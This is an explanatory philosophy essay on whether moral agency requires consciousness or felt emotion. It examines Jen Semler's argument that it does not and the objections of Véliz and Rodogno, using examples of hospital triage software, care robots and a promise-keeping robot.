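# Moral agency without emotion, and whether AI systems should make moral decisions

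## What moral agency, felt emotion and delegation mean

A moral agent is an entity that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could be a moral agent without feelings, and the question has become more pressing now that AI systems advise judges and help care for older people. Jen Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) argues that a moral agent need not have any experiences, including feelings. Semler also thinks that, for now, people should make moral decisions themselves rather than delegate them to AI. The two views are compatible, but explaining why requires some definitions.

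Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed left and two patients who need it. A 71-year-old woman with pneumonia will very probably live with the bed and has some chance without it. A 34-year-old man hurt in a car crash will die without the bed and may well die even with it. The hospital uses software that processes both charts, estimates the odds and selects who gets the bed. Estimating the odds is a medical task, but whether the bed should go to the patient with the better odds or the one with no other hope is a moral question that no amount of medical data will settle.

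People tend to confuse three questions about this arrangement. Can the system be a moral agent, one that makes its own choice and can be to blame for it? Must a moral agent feel something, such as pity for the patient who loses out? And may the hospital let the system decide? Answering one does not settle the others. A hospital might own a system that is a moral agent and still have good reason to leave the choice to a doctor. It could also defend using a fixed scoring rule, which nobody would call a moral agent, because the rule is quick and treats similar cases the same way.

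### Moral agents and moral patients

Semler briefly defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action". Her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), illustrates the idea with a wrecked house. If a gust of wind or a giraffe destroys a man's house, he has suffered a loss, but nobody has wronged him. If a human destroys it, he can ask why she did it, whether she had an excuse and what she owes him. A toddler acts on purpose but has no concept of moral wrongness, and so is an agent but not a moral agent.

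Other writers use the term for entities that have moral obligations, that deserve praise and blame, or that simply handle moral matters competently, and Semler points out that an entity can fit one of these descriptions without fitting another. People who build machines often use the term even more loosely. Catrin Misselhorn's *Artificial Moral Agents* (2022) describes a well-known scale by the philosopher James Moor. The lowest level is "ethical impact agents", which merely have good or bad effects, such as a watch that reminds its owner of appointments. "Implicit ethical agents" are next, and have some value built into them by their designers, such as an aircraft alarm that sounds when the ground is too near. "Explicit ethical agents" process morally relevant information and use it to reach decisions, much as a chess program does with positions on the board. "Full ethical agents" also have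 consciousness, intentionality (states that are about something, as beliefs are) and free will.

The hospital's system could count as an explicit ethical agent on Moor's scale and still fail Semler's definition, because sorting morally relevant data does not make it responsible for the result. Moor's top category has a different drawback. It includes consciousness by definition, and Semler disputes that moral agency requires it. In the stricter sense, an artificial moral agent is an AI system that meets the conditions of moral agency, whatever those turn out to be. Such a system is hypothetical, and Semler said in the podcast interview *Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (Byford and Semler, 2026) that no existing AI system is even close.

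A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong, because its interests or rights count for their own sake. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, and on most views so is a dog. On the usual view, all moral agents are also moral patients, as human adults are. Semler sees no obvious reason why an entity could not be an agent without being a patient, able to wrong others but not to be wronged itself, and she warns against assuming otherwise. If the capacity to feel good or bad is what makes an entity a patient, then assuming that all agents are patients means assuming, without argument, that all agents feel.

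### Delegating a moral decision

Delegating a moral decision means committing to let another person or a system settle a question with moral stakes. This commitment distinguishes delegating from taking advice. A hospital has delegated if its policy gives a bed to whichever patient the system ranks higher, but not if its doctors read the ranking and then decide for themselves. Some arrangements are less clear, such as a policy that lets doctors overrule the system in a ward where no doctor ever does.

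A machine can face moral decisions even when the stakes are not life and death. Misselhorn gives the example of a care robot in an old woman's home, which has to decide how often to nag her to take her medicine, and how long to wait before alerting her relatives if she has not moved for a while. Her health, her privacy and her wish to run her own life can conflict. One might object that the robot only carries out its designers' decisions. Misselhorn replies that the programmers of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading players at the board game Go, supplied its procedures but could not foresee its moves. This shows that the designers did not make each particular choice, but not that the machine is a moral agent, since dice are unpredictable too.

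A full moral agent can still be the wrong one to make a decision. A doctor choosing between two patients, one of whom is her brother, is as much a moral agent as her colleagues, but she should leave the decision to them. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, starts with two human doctors who are equally good at medicine and both competent moral agents, so there is no reason to prefer that one or the other decide. Semler resists extending this indifference to an equally competent artificial moral agent, arguing that some decisions call for more than moral agency.

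### Phenomenal consciousness and the zombie

Phenomenal consciousness is first-person experience, such as the pain of a toothache. In Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to have one. Ned Block calls a mental state access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, memory and other mental work. When a doctor reads a potassium level off a chart, she has access consciousness of it because she can remember it, report it and draw conclusions from it. If she has a headache as she reads, the throbbing she feels is phenomenal consciousness. The two usually occur together in ordinary life, since she can also report the headache and take a pill for it.

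Semler accepts that a moral agent must have access consciousness, but disputes whether it must also have phenomenal consciousness. Some writers instead use the term "sentience", which in its narrower sense means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Seeing a square is an experience, but it usually feels neither good nor bad.

Philosophers separate access from experience by imagining a philosophical zombie, a creature David Chalmers made famous in the 1990s. A zombie is a functional duplicate of a human that has no phenomenal consciousness. It uses information and behaves exactly as a human does. If it touches a hot stove, it yells, pulls its hand away and is more careful next time, but it feels no pain. Some philosophers doubt that the idea is even coherent. Others use it to consider what would be lost if experience were removed while thought and behaviour stayed the same. Semler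 argues that nothing necessary for moral agency would be lost, while others use the same creature, under the name "moral zombie", to argue the opposite.

No existing AI system is a zombie in this sense. A zombie is functionally identical to a human, and the hospital's software doesn't come close, so even if zombies were moral agents, it wouldn't follow that the software is one. Semler holds that being a zombie is sufficient for moral agency but not necessary, since a robot whose mind worked quite differently from a human's would also qualify if it had the right capacities.

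### Felt emotion, functional emotion and empathy

A felt emotion is an emotion as someone experiences it, such as the sting of guilt, so by definition it requires phenomenal consciousness. A functional emotion is a state that plays the role of an emotion in thought and behaviour, whether or not anyone feels it. For example, a nurse who has given a patient the wrong dose keeps thinking about the mistake, tells the family, apologises, and reads every label twice for months afterwards. She also feels dreadful. Everything except the dreadful feeling belongs to guilt's function, and a zombie nurse, who is identical but has no phenomenal consciousness, would do all of it.

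Semler allows artificial moral agents at most "functional or behavioral equivalents of emotions", and the two kinds differ. A functional equivalent has to change what the system attends to and what it does. In her thesis, Semler gives the example of anger. An artificial moral agent might keep its distance from someone who had stolen from it, without feeling angry. People can easily credit a machine with a functional emotion when it has something less. A system may store the information that people hate being lied to, and reason with it, while nothing inside the system works the way guilt works. Or a program may print an apology and then handle the next case exactly as it handled the last, which is only a thin behavioural equivalent.

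Empathy divides in a similar way. Cognitive empathy is knowing or working out what another person feels, and affective empathy is feeling something of it oneself. Semler takes the distinction from the philosopher Elisa Aaltola. A doctor telling a father that his son did not get the bed shows cognitive empathy if she sees that his silence is shock, not calm, and so slows down and repeats the news. If her own throat tightens as she speaks, she is also showing affective empathy. A good con artist has plenty of cognitive empathy but may have little affective empathy. Because affective empathy involves feeling, an agent without phenomenal consciousness could have only cognitive empathy.

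### What follows for emotion

Semler argues that an entity could have the four capacities she treats as central to moral agency (action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding) without phenomenal consciousness. Her published thesis is about consciousness rather than emotion, but felt emotion requires phenomenal consciousness. So if a moral agent can lack phenomenal consciousness, it can also lack felt emotion.

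Showing that a moral agent can lack felt emotions would not show that it can lack consciousness, since a creature might see colours and hear sounds without ever feeling an emotion. But proving that moral agents must have felt emotions would refute Semler's thesis that they need not be conscious, because felt emotions are conscious states. Semler observes that her opponents seem to be thinking mainly of felt emotions and other states that feel good or bad.

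Semler's argument does not show that an agent could do without functional emotions. In humans, guilt and sympathy provide much of the motivation to act well. Semler grants that an agent without feelings would need another source of motivation, and she suggests that a nonconscious agent could act on a desire for others to be well off. But suppose a future version of the hospital's system had such a desire, and the desire made it quick to notice suffering, slow to discount it, and prone to go back over its own mistakes. It is hard to see why that would not count as functional concern and some functional guilt. One could therefore accept every argument Semler makes and still hold that all moral agents need functional emotions. The zombie example does not help decide this, because the zombie has every functional emotion that a human has.

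"Morality needs emotion" can mean at least three things:

- Emotion helps humans to act morally.
- Humans cannot act morally without emotion.
- No possible agent could act morally without emotion.

Semler accepts that emotions such as guilt and empathy alert people to what matters and make it easier to do the right thing. She says humans may even need emotion to be moral agents. She disputes only the claim that every possible moral agent must have felt emotion.

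Suppose researchers found that every person who lost the ability to feel also lost the ability to tell right from wrong. That would not show that every mind must work the same way. Moral agency and moral emotions go together in humans, but Semler warns against concluding that they must go together everywhere. The same caution applies to evidence on her side. A person with blunted feelings who reasons well about morality still feels something, so that person's case can't establish that a mind with no feelings at all would reason well about morality.

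David Hume and Immanuel Kant gave this dispute its classic form in the eighteenth century. For Hume, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality* explains, to judge a character trait virtuous is to feel approval of it when one sets aside one's own interests. Reason works out the trait's likely effects, and the feeling makes the moral distinction, so morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". It follows, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, that purely rational beings with no feelings could not understand the difference between virtue and vice. This is very close to the claim about every possible agent. Kant thought that the moral law binds all rational beings and that feelings are too variable to support it. If duty rested on feeling, it would bind tender-hearted people more tightly than cold ones. His agent uses reason to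 ask whether she could will the principle of her action as a law for everyone. But he also counted moral feeling and conscience among the conditions that make a person receptive to duty, and thought compassion could move people when the thought of duty alone might not. Semler is closer to Kant on which agents are possible, though she does not derive her view from his moral law. She asks whether each capacity that moral agency seems to need could exist without experience.

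## Semler's argument that a moral agent need not feel

Semler opens her article by imagining a team of computer scientists who recruit philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. Their technology is far ahead of today's, and they can give the robot almost any capacity except consciousness. Semler argues that the team could still succeed. She focuses on the capacities moral agency requires that seem most likely to depend on conscious experience, and checks whether they do.

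She does not number her steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding.
2. An entity could act without phenomenal consciousness.
3. It could possess moral concepts without phenomenal consciousness.
4. It could respond to moral reasons without phenomenal consciousness.
5. It could have moral understanding without phenomenal consciousness.
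6. One entity could have all four capacities together without phenomenal consciousness.
7. Moral agency requires nothing else that depends on phenomenal consciousness.
8. So an entity could be a moral agent without phenomenal consciousness, and therefore without felt emotion.

Most of the article defends premises 2 to 5. Semler also needs premises 6 and 7, because she claims only that the four capacities are necessary for moral agency, not that they are enough. She defends premise 7 mainly by replying to the objection that nobody can be motivated to act well without feelings.

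Suppose the team has finished its robot, and the robot has promised a neighbour to meet her six o'clock train and carry her suitcase home. On the way to the station, it finds a cyclist lying in the road, bleeding from his leg. Nobody else is around. If the robot stops to help, nobody will be there to meet the neighbour.

### Action

On the standard philosophical theory, a movement counts as an intentional action if the right mental states, usually taken to be beliefs, desires and intentions, caused it in the right way. When the robot kneels beside the cyclist, it acts intentionally if it believes he is bleeding, wants him to recover and intends to stop the blood, and if those states cause it to kneel. So Semler has to show that none of these states needs to be felt.

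Belief looks like the easiest case. Semler imagines a woman called Kaitlyn who believes that Switzerland is a country. She relies on this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, but holding it doesn't feel like anything to her. This fits the leading theories, which define belief without referring to experience. Some philosophers take a belief to be an internal representation, others a pattern in how someone behaves, and others a state with certain typical causes and effects.

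Desire is harder to separate from feeling, because wanting something often does feel like something. Semler relies on the popular view that a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. On this view, a teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard, and reach for it, without feeling any longing. Her further goal of sharing what she knows need not come with a feeling either. On the rival view, wanting something involves taking pleasure in it or looking forward to that pleasure. Semler, following the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, objects that if getting what one wants causes the pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire, since causes and effects are different things.

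This argument is too quick. A glass's fragility is distinct from its breaking, but nobody could explain fragility without mentioning breaking. Similarly, a desire could be a readiness to feel pleasure, which is distinct from the pleasure but impossible for something that can't feel any. Semler's case on desire therefore depends more on the popularity of the functional view than on a refutation of its rival.

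Intentions are more like plans than feelings. Someone who intends to raise her arm may feel its weight, but that is not what intending feels like. The robot can decide to stop, look for something to press against the wound and give up on reaching the station by six, all without feeling anything.

### Moral concepts

Semler counts an entity as having a concept if it can use the concept accurately and appropriately, a standard she means to be demanding. The entity may need to recombine its concepts, so that if it can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, it can also think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. It should be able to tell a moral rule from a convention, like a child who knows that hitting a classmate is wrong in a way that wearing pyjamas to school is not. This last test can't be sufficient by itself. Semler notes in her thesis that large language models can pass it by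 learning statistical patterns, and she does not regard them as moral agents.

Some concepts that matter to morality, such as equality, have no obvious link with experience. Promising is a little more closely linked, because people often feel bound by a promise and know how it feels when someone breaks one. But the robot can have the concept without either feeling. It knows that it told the neighbour it would be there, that she therefore made no other arrangements, and that she can release it from the promise but it can't release itself.

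Pain is the hardest case for Semler. She separates a first-person concept of pain, which includes how pain feels, from a third-person concept, which people use to think about someone else's pain. The robot has only the third-person concept. It knows that injuries usually cause pain, that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler argues that this is enough for the robot to know what it owes the cyclist. In her thesis, she compares this to grief. Someone who has never lost anybody has an incomplete concept of grief, but it would be strange to say they have none, and nobody has a complete concept of anything.

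The comparison is of limited help, since a person who has never grieved has at least been sad. An opponent can also grant that the robot knows the causes and effects of pain, but doubt that it knows pain is bad except by taking people's word for it. Raffaele Rodogno holds that nobody can properly grasp wrongness without moral emotions. Semler replies that this demands too much for having a concept, and that one can acquire concepts perfectly well from testimony or examples. She seems right about concepts, but it is harder to show that a robot without feelings could have moral understanding, which on her account goes beyond taking people's word for things.

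### Responsiveness to moral reasons

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts.

Sensitivity means noticing which facts matter morally. The robot passes a parked van, a puddle and a bleeding man, and it has to pick out the man. People often do this through feeling, as when they wince at a wound, but they can also read a report or hear from a friend that someone is hurt. The robot could go by the blood, the groans or what the cyclist says. Semler argues that it doesn't matter how an agent gets this information, as long as it does, though she allows that an agent without feelings might have to be better at the other methods to compensate.

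Recognising reasons as reasons is a further step. The robot might register that the man's injury is a moral matter and still give it no role in deciding what to do. It has to treat the injury as counting in favour of stopping. Semler distinguishes this ability from sensitivity with the example of a man who knows that causing pain counts against an act but is bad at reading faces, and so often misses that somebody is in pain. The robot's promise is a second reason, which counts in favour of walking on. If the robot treats it as a reason, the promise should still matter after the robot has decided to break it. The robot should ring the neighbour to explain, and later it should probably apologise.

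An agent's behaviour doesn't always show whether it has recognised a reason. In her thesis, Semler points out that an agent may recognise a reason but not act on it because another reason outweighs it, or because the agent doesn't care or is weak-willed. She suggests talking to the agent about its reasoning, or examining that reasoning in some other way, such as by looking at patterns of neural activity.

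Regulative control means that the agent would decide differently if the reasons were different. If an ambulance crew were already treating the cyclist, the robot should carry on to the station. It should probably also carry on if the cyclist had only grazed his knee and the robot was bringing the neighbour insulin that she urgently needed. If she had phoned to say she was taking a taxi, the robot would no longer have a promise to weigh. A robot that stopped in all of these cases would be reacting to the sight of blood, not to the reasons for or against stopping.

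None of these three parts mentions feeling. Carissa Véliz, who supervised Semler's thesis, thinks that an agent has to feel moved by its reasons. Semler answers that people sometimes decide well while feeling little, or while their feelings favor a different choice. Even if we learned that someone had made a long series of careful moral decisions without any influence from her feelings, Semler says, we would not conclude that she was unresponsive to moral reasons.

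### Moral understanding

Someone can act on a reason without understanding it. In her thesis, Semler gives the example of people who assemble furniture from instructions without knowing why the pieces go together in that order. A robot could follow a moral rulebook in the same way. Semler borrows a list of six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, her thesis supervisor, to explain what understanding adds.

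Take the claim that the robot was right to break its promise. The explanation is that the cyclist was losing blood and had nobody else to help him, while the neighbour only had to wait. An agent that understands why the claim is true can:

1. follow this explanation when somebody else gives it;
2. explain in its own words why breaking the promise was right;
3. work out from the blood, the empty road and the short wait that it should break the promise;
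4. draw the matching conclusion from similar facts, such as a promise to return a library book and a child who has fallen off a wall;
5. start from the verdict that breaking the promise was right, and supply the correct explanation;
6. do the same for the verdict about the child and the library book.

Semler argues that all six are abilities to reason and apply concepts, and that none of them requires experience. People often feel that they understand something, but that feeling is an unreliable sign that they do. Teachers test students' understanding by asking them to explain the material and apply it to new problems, and one could test the robot in the same way.

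This shows that understanding differs from the feeling of understanding, but it doesn't yet answer the critic who thinks that some reasons, such as the reason why pain matters, make full sense only to those who have felt something. Semler replies that people often have moral understanding without the relevant experience. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that another person is one. People understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like. Even when people have had a related experience, it may not be what gives them understanding, since having been sad doesn't qualify anyone to say she understands depression.

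Véliz, however, holds that a moral agent needn't have felt every kind of pain, only enough to have a sense of what pleasure and pain are. The examples of refugees and octopuses don't contradict this, because everybody in them has felt something. Semler concedes the point. She writes that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that one is possible "is, to some extent, speculative". But she thinks the critic still has to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why a slight acquaintance with pain would help anyone understand the rest of morality, such as broken promises. The second challenge is stronger. Having felt pain might help the robot if the cyclist's pain were all that mattered in the example, but it is not obvious how it would help the robot see why the neighbour has a claim on it.

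### Having the capacity and exercising it

Semler distinguishes between having the capacities of a moral agent and using them on a given occasion. Similarly, someone who speaks French still has that ability while asleep, although she isn't using it. Consciousness might be necessary for having the capacities or for using them, and Semler's article is about whether it is necessary for having them.

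The distinction separates her from several philosophers who had already played down the role of consciousness. Nomy Arpaly and George Sher, for instance, have argued that people can act well or badly without being aware of their reasons, or of the features of the situation that matter. Their claim is about particular actions by conscious people, whereas Semler claims that an entity could be a moral agent without ever having been conscious. Evidence for their claim, such as a driver who brakes without noticing it, does not automatically support Semler's.

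An agent that had the capacities but could never use them would be a moral agent in name only, so Semler's thesis also considers how an agent could use them. She argues that something other than feelings could motivate and guide it. Hatcher's view in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness* would limit what she can claim. On that view, a person can be blameworthy only for what she does in response to a reason of which she is conscious, because only then does she exercise the kind of control that is distinctive of persons. The robot could be conscious of the cyclist's injury in the access sense, because the information is available to its memory and reasoning. But if Hatcher's condition requires experience, the robot could have every capacity on Semler's list and never be to blame for anything.

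### The charge of dilution and the burden of proof

An anonymous reviewer for the journal worried that Semler had diluted the idea of a moral agent until an unfeeling robot could satisfy it. Some philosophers do loosen the criteria. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, for example, defend a "mind-less morality" in which a moral agent doesn't need mental states. Semler keeps the stricter criteria and argues that a nonconscious entity could meet them. Such an entity would have beliefs and desires, act on them, use moral concepts and explain itself, so she thinks it fits her original definition of a genuine source of moral action.

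A critic of Semler could insist that only conscious, intentional actions make someone a genuine source of moral action. Semler says this claim needs an argument and may rule out too much. People do many things without consciously attending to them, and on the critic's view they would not be exercising moral agency in any of these cases. Yet a driver who brakes for a child before she is aware of having seen him surely deserves credit for it.

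A critic can fairly reply that the driver's reflexes come from years of conscious driving and conscious concern for other people, which the robot lacks. An unconscious act might get its moral standing from the rest of the agent's conscious life. Semler's warning therefore works against critics who require consciousness at the moment of action, but not against those who require it somewhere in the agent's history. She accepts that she won't persuade anyone whose theory of responsibility centres on felt emotions.

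Semler says her conclusion can be read in two ways. On the stronger reading, the team's robot would be a moral agent. On the weaker reading, she has shifted the burden of proof, so anyone who still thinks consciousness is necessary must explain why an entity without it can't properly meet one of her four criteria, or name a further capacity that moral agency requires and that depends on consciousness.

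If nobody can produce the explanation that Semler asks for, people have no good reason to think consciousness is necessary for moral agency. But this would not establish that a nonconscious moral agent is possible, because there might be an obstacle that nobody has identified. Semler concludes in the thesis that the consciousness requirement "fails", but says more cautiously in the published article that the argument puts pressure on the requirement. The more cautious claim is closer to what the arguments support.

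### From some unfelt beliefs to a mind without feeling

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the article yet. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, reach a similar conclusion with a parallel argument. John Rawls held that a person, for political purposes, is someone with the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires sentience. Like Semler, they defend a claim about what is possible, and they do not think current AI systems have these capacities. The most serious problem for Semler's argument comes from older work on belief.

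Semler's claims about belief and desire concern particular beliefs and desires in conscious people. In her thesis, she explicitly goes further, saying that once it is clear that some beliefs, desires and intentions involve no consciousness, we can imagine an entity that has only mental states of that kind. But what is possible for some is not always possible for all. Any one customer of a bank can withdraw all her savings, but all the customers can't do so at once, because each withdrawal relies on the others leaving their money in. So it matters whether unfelt beliefs rely on a conscious life in a similar way.

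*The Mental Lives of Zombies* defends the view that belief requires consciousness. It agrees with Semler that beliefs have no feel of their own, but it takes a belief to be a disposition to make conscious judgments. Kaitlyn feels nothing about Switzerland while she packs, but she would consciously judge that it is a country if someone asked her, and on this view her belief consists in that disposition. Something that could never make a conscious judgment would therefore have no beliefs, however intelligently it behaved.

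Even then, the robot could represent the world, since the same paper allows that a state can do this without any connection to consciousness. In the Titchener illusion, a coin looks bigger or smaller than it is, but people who reach for it still open their fingers to the right width, so some part of their visual system represents the size correctly even though their conscious experience of it is wrong. The robot could have similar states about the cyclist's leg. According to *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, though, a state can play a role in rational thought only if its content can become conscious. If that is correct, the problem for Semler's argument goes well beyond belief, because an entity with no rational states couldn't take the cyclist's injury as a reason for anything.

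Semler has a promising reply. David Chalmers suggested subtracting experience from the concept of belief and calling what is left "pseudobelief", which he thought would explain most of what belief explains. Suppose the robot has only pseudobeliefs. They still respond to evidence, so if the cyclist stands up and turns out to be an actor covered in stage blood, the robot changes its mind and heads for the station. The critic has to explain why pseudobelief isn't good enough for moral agency. Saying that it isn't really belief is not enough, since that may be only a point about a word. Eric Schwitzgebel, who treats belief as a cluster of dispositions, would presumably say that there is no fact of the matter about whether a creature with only some of these dispositions believes anything.

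The claim about rationality concerns more than the meaning of a word, but it can also be challenged. The reason for accepting unconscious representations is that psychologists need them to explain what people do. Rationality seems just as necessary to explain what the robot did. The robot broke its promise because it had good evidence that a man was hurt, and its action would be hard to understand without an explanation like that.

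So the step from some beliefs to all of them depends on a theory of belief that philosophers dispute, though it isn't plainly mistaken. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) leaves the question open because philosophers disagree about whether beliefs and desires require consciousness. Corporations come closest to being a real example that could settle it. Some philosophers regard them as moral agents, and a corporation presumably has no experiences of its own, but as Semler acknowledges, its members do.

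### What the zombie case assumes

Semler turns to the philosophical zombie when she has no more examples from human life. She says that because a zombie functions exactly as a human does, it will use the concept of moral wrongness just as humans do. Later she describes a zombie that has harmed someone. It knows its action was wrong, can explain why, and might offer the victim compensation. She asks why its inability to share the victim's feelings should stop anyone from holding it responsible.

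In this description, the zombie already knows things, which is part of what is in dispute. *The Mental Lives of Zombies* sets out the usual argument that a zombie can think. We can conceive of a functional duplicate of a human that has no consciousness, but not of one that has no beliefs and does no reasoning, so we can conceive of a creature that thinks without being conscious. A philosopher who ties belief to conscious judgment will accept the first premise and reject the second. Such a philosopher would say that Semler has described something that behaves exactly like a person who knows she did wrong, and has added the claim that it knows this without showing that it does.

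Others would object earlier in the argument, to the claim that zombies are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* reports that many philosophers think zombies are conceivable, but only some think they are possible. If consciousness consists in how a mind works, then a functional duplicate of a human would be conscious, and the zombies Semler describes could not exist. The team building the robot might also find that giving it moral concepts, responsiveness to reasons and understanding had made it conscious. Semler's conclusion would then depend on whether some other design, less like a human mind, could have the four capacities without consciousness.

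The zombie example thus illustrates Semler's view better than it supports it. She could appeal instead to "conscious inessentialism", which Flanagan and Polger defend in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*. This is the thesis that any intelligent activity could in principle be done without consciousness, even if humans do it consciously. If the thesis is true, it applies to weighing a promise against an injury as well as to playing chess. But a critic could accept it and still deny that a robot that does everything a moral agent does is responsible for any of its actions.

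### Whether the four capacities add up

Suppose one part of the robot produces excellent moral explanations, while a separate part decides what to do without consulting the first. The robot would have Hills's six abilities and might respond to the cyclist just as it should, but its understanding would play no part in its decision to stop. A moral agent's capacities have to work together, and we can't tell whether this requires consciousness by examining each capacity separately.

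Semler accepts in her thesis that capacities can matter in combination. She suggests that an entity with both sentience and autonomy might have a right to life even if neither capacity alone would give it one. She adds that some forms of moral responsibility might also follow only from several capacities together. She says this to defend the category of moral agents against people who would rather discuss each capacity separately, but it also applies to her own list.

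Access consciousness, which Semler already requires, supplies at least part of an answer. If the robot's understanding of why the injury outweighs the promise is available to the process that decides whether to stop, it can guide what the robot does. A critic who thinks experience is also needed would have to say what it adds once the information has reached every part of the robot that uses it. Perhaps humans need experience for the information to reach those parts, but even then a cable might do the same job in a robot.

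Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point to another easily overlooked condition, which is lasting long enough. The two capacities they describe belong to someone who exercises them over a whole life, and they doubt that a copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes could be a person, even if it were sentient. For example, a robot whose memory the team erased every night could promise on Monday to meet Tuesday's train, but on Tuesday it would not remember the promise. To keep its promises, the robot would have to keep track of its commitments from one day to the next, but it is hard to see why it would have to feel anything to do that.

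## The argument that a moral agent must be able to feel

Philosophers who think that a moral agent must be able to feel usually argue that something else moral agents need, such as moral understanding or concern for other people, depends on feeling. They rarely treat their view as true by definition. Even if moral understanding or concern depends on feeling in humans, they still have to show that it would in every possible agent.

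### Véliz's moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines philosophical zombies that act in morally significant ways. A moral zombie gives to charity, protects people from injustice, insults strangers and betrays its friends, but it feels no joy when it saves a life and no guilt when it takes one. Véliz accepts that we can imagine such creatures, and that they would do good and harm. But causing harm doesn't make something an agent, since hurricanes cause harm too. She concludes that we can't coherently imagine moral zombies as moral agents, because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

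Véliz argues that moral agents need autonomy and moral responsibility, and that zombies have neither. Nomy Arpaly distinguishes eight senses of "autonomy", and Véliz thinks most of them don't help identify moral agents. For example, a tornado moves without anyone's help and a chess program works out its own moves, but neither is a moral agent. Véliz keeps two senses, governing oneself and responding to reasons.

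The algorithms she discusses fail on both counts. Software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges may look for people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on ads for payday loans. It can't wonder whether preying on them is wrong, or leave for a more ethical job. But a moral zombie could resign in protest, since it does whatever a human would do, so the software's failures are little evidence that zombies would fail too. If the software fails because it can't question its goals, giving it that ability might be enough, even without feelings.

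So Véliz needs a separate argument about zombies. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz thinks it is unclear whether a zombie that has never felt pain has responded to the reason she gave. It knows she wants it to move, but her reason was her pain. Véliz thinks nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain.

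Véliz borrows from Arpaly the idea that someone deserves praise for doing the right thing only if she does it for the reasons that make it right. If the zombie moves merely because somebody told it to, it deserves no credit for kindness. But moving is right because the woman is in pain, whether or not the zombie has ever felt pain itself. So if the zombie believes that she is in pain and moves for that reason, it seems to act for the reason Arpaly requires. Véliz has to answer that the zombie can't really have this reason because it doesn't know what pain is, so her argument about responsibility also depends on her claims about understanding.

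Véliz describes sentience as the basis of an "internal moral lab". Before people act, they imagine what might happen. Someone who realises she could badly injure another person may flinch as she remembers being hurt, and someone planning a treat for a friend may smile because she knows how pleasant happiness is. Even people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because they have some idea of what pain is like. Véliz says that for an AI system that has never felt anything, values would only be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

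Some of the lab's work doesn't seem to need feeling. An agent could predict, without flinching, that its weight will hurt the woman's foot, and use the prediction to decide where to stand. *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (Madva, 2019) describes Neil Levy's view that only access consciousness matters for moral responsibility. If Levy is right, the prediction is enough, as long as the agent can deliberate and act on it. Véliz must hold that people learn something from the flinch that the prediction leaves out.

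### From one's own pain to an octopus's

Semler gives the example of people judging that an octopus's suffering matters. Véliz can say that they extrapolate from their own pain, whereas a zombie has nothing to extrapolate from. Semler doubts that people's understanding comes from this extrapolation, and she draws on Lidal Dror's work on oppression to explain why. Dror argues that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression because they have more relevant experience and more motivation to learn about it, but that nothing in principle stops other people from learning the same things. Outsiders may never know exactly what the victims' pain feels like, but Dror thinks the important thing is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much.

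On this view, the zombie needs to know that the woman's foot hurts and how badly. It can learn this from what she says, how she limps and what she would give up to avoid being hurt that way again. It might even judge the pain better than a human who relies on his own experience. A man who has always shrugged off having his toes stepped on could easily underestimate how much it hurts someone with arthritis.

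However, Dror is comparing people who have all been hurt at some time. Suppose humans met aliens who had a kind of experience quite unlike any human feeling, and who would give up years of their lives to avoid it. Humans could surely understand that it would be wrong to inflict it on them, even though they had never felt anything similar, which seems to support Semler. But Véliz can reply that humans know what it is for an experience to be bad for someone because they have had bad experiences. A zombie has had none, so although it knows that the aliens avoid the experience, it may not understand that the experience is bad for them.

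Véliz describes how humans use their experience, but she doesn't show that other kinds of agent would need it too. She also says that zombies may fail to respond to reasons "at least in some moral cases", which is a weaker claim than her conclusion that they could never be moral agents. A zombie that didn't understand pain might still understand why it shouldn't leave someone else to pay for its dinner.

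### Rodogno's colour analogy

Raffaele Rodogno's argument would cover the restaurant bill too, because it concerns the concept of moral wrongness in general. Rodogno is a neo-sentimentalist. Neo-sentimentalists hold that to think an act is wrong is, roughly, to think that certain emotions are warranted, such as guilt in the person who did it or anger in others. So he holds, in a passage that Semler quotes, that we can use the concept correctly only if we "master the normative attribution of certain emotions", which means knowing when people should feel guilty or angry and not just when they do.

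Rodogno compares wrongness with the colour red. He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches. She can sort red apples from green ones and draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw. But he thinks she can't grasp the connections between colours and states of mind, such as happiness or calm, because those connections depend on what the colours look like. Similarly, he thinks someone without moral emotions would miss part of what it means for an act to be wrong.

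Semler thinks this sets the standard too high. A woman who can sort apples by colour surely has the concept of red, even if she misses a few of its connections. Semler compares her with Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about the world but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers argue about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red, but Semler says they take it for granted that she already had the concept. The comparison is less useful for wrongness. Mary knows what it is to see because she has seen black and white, but an agent without moral emotions has no comparable experience to start from.

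Semler also doubts that the blind woman would miss these connections. She could learn that blue makes people feel calm and study how this happens in the brain. She might work out for herself that red suggests anger, because it is the colour of fire and blood. In the same way, an agent that had never felt guilty could learn what makes people feel guilty.

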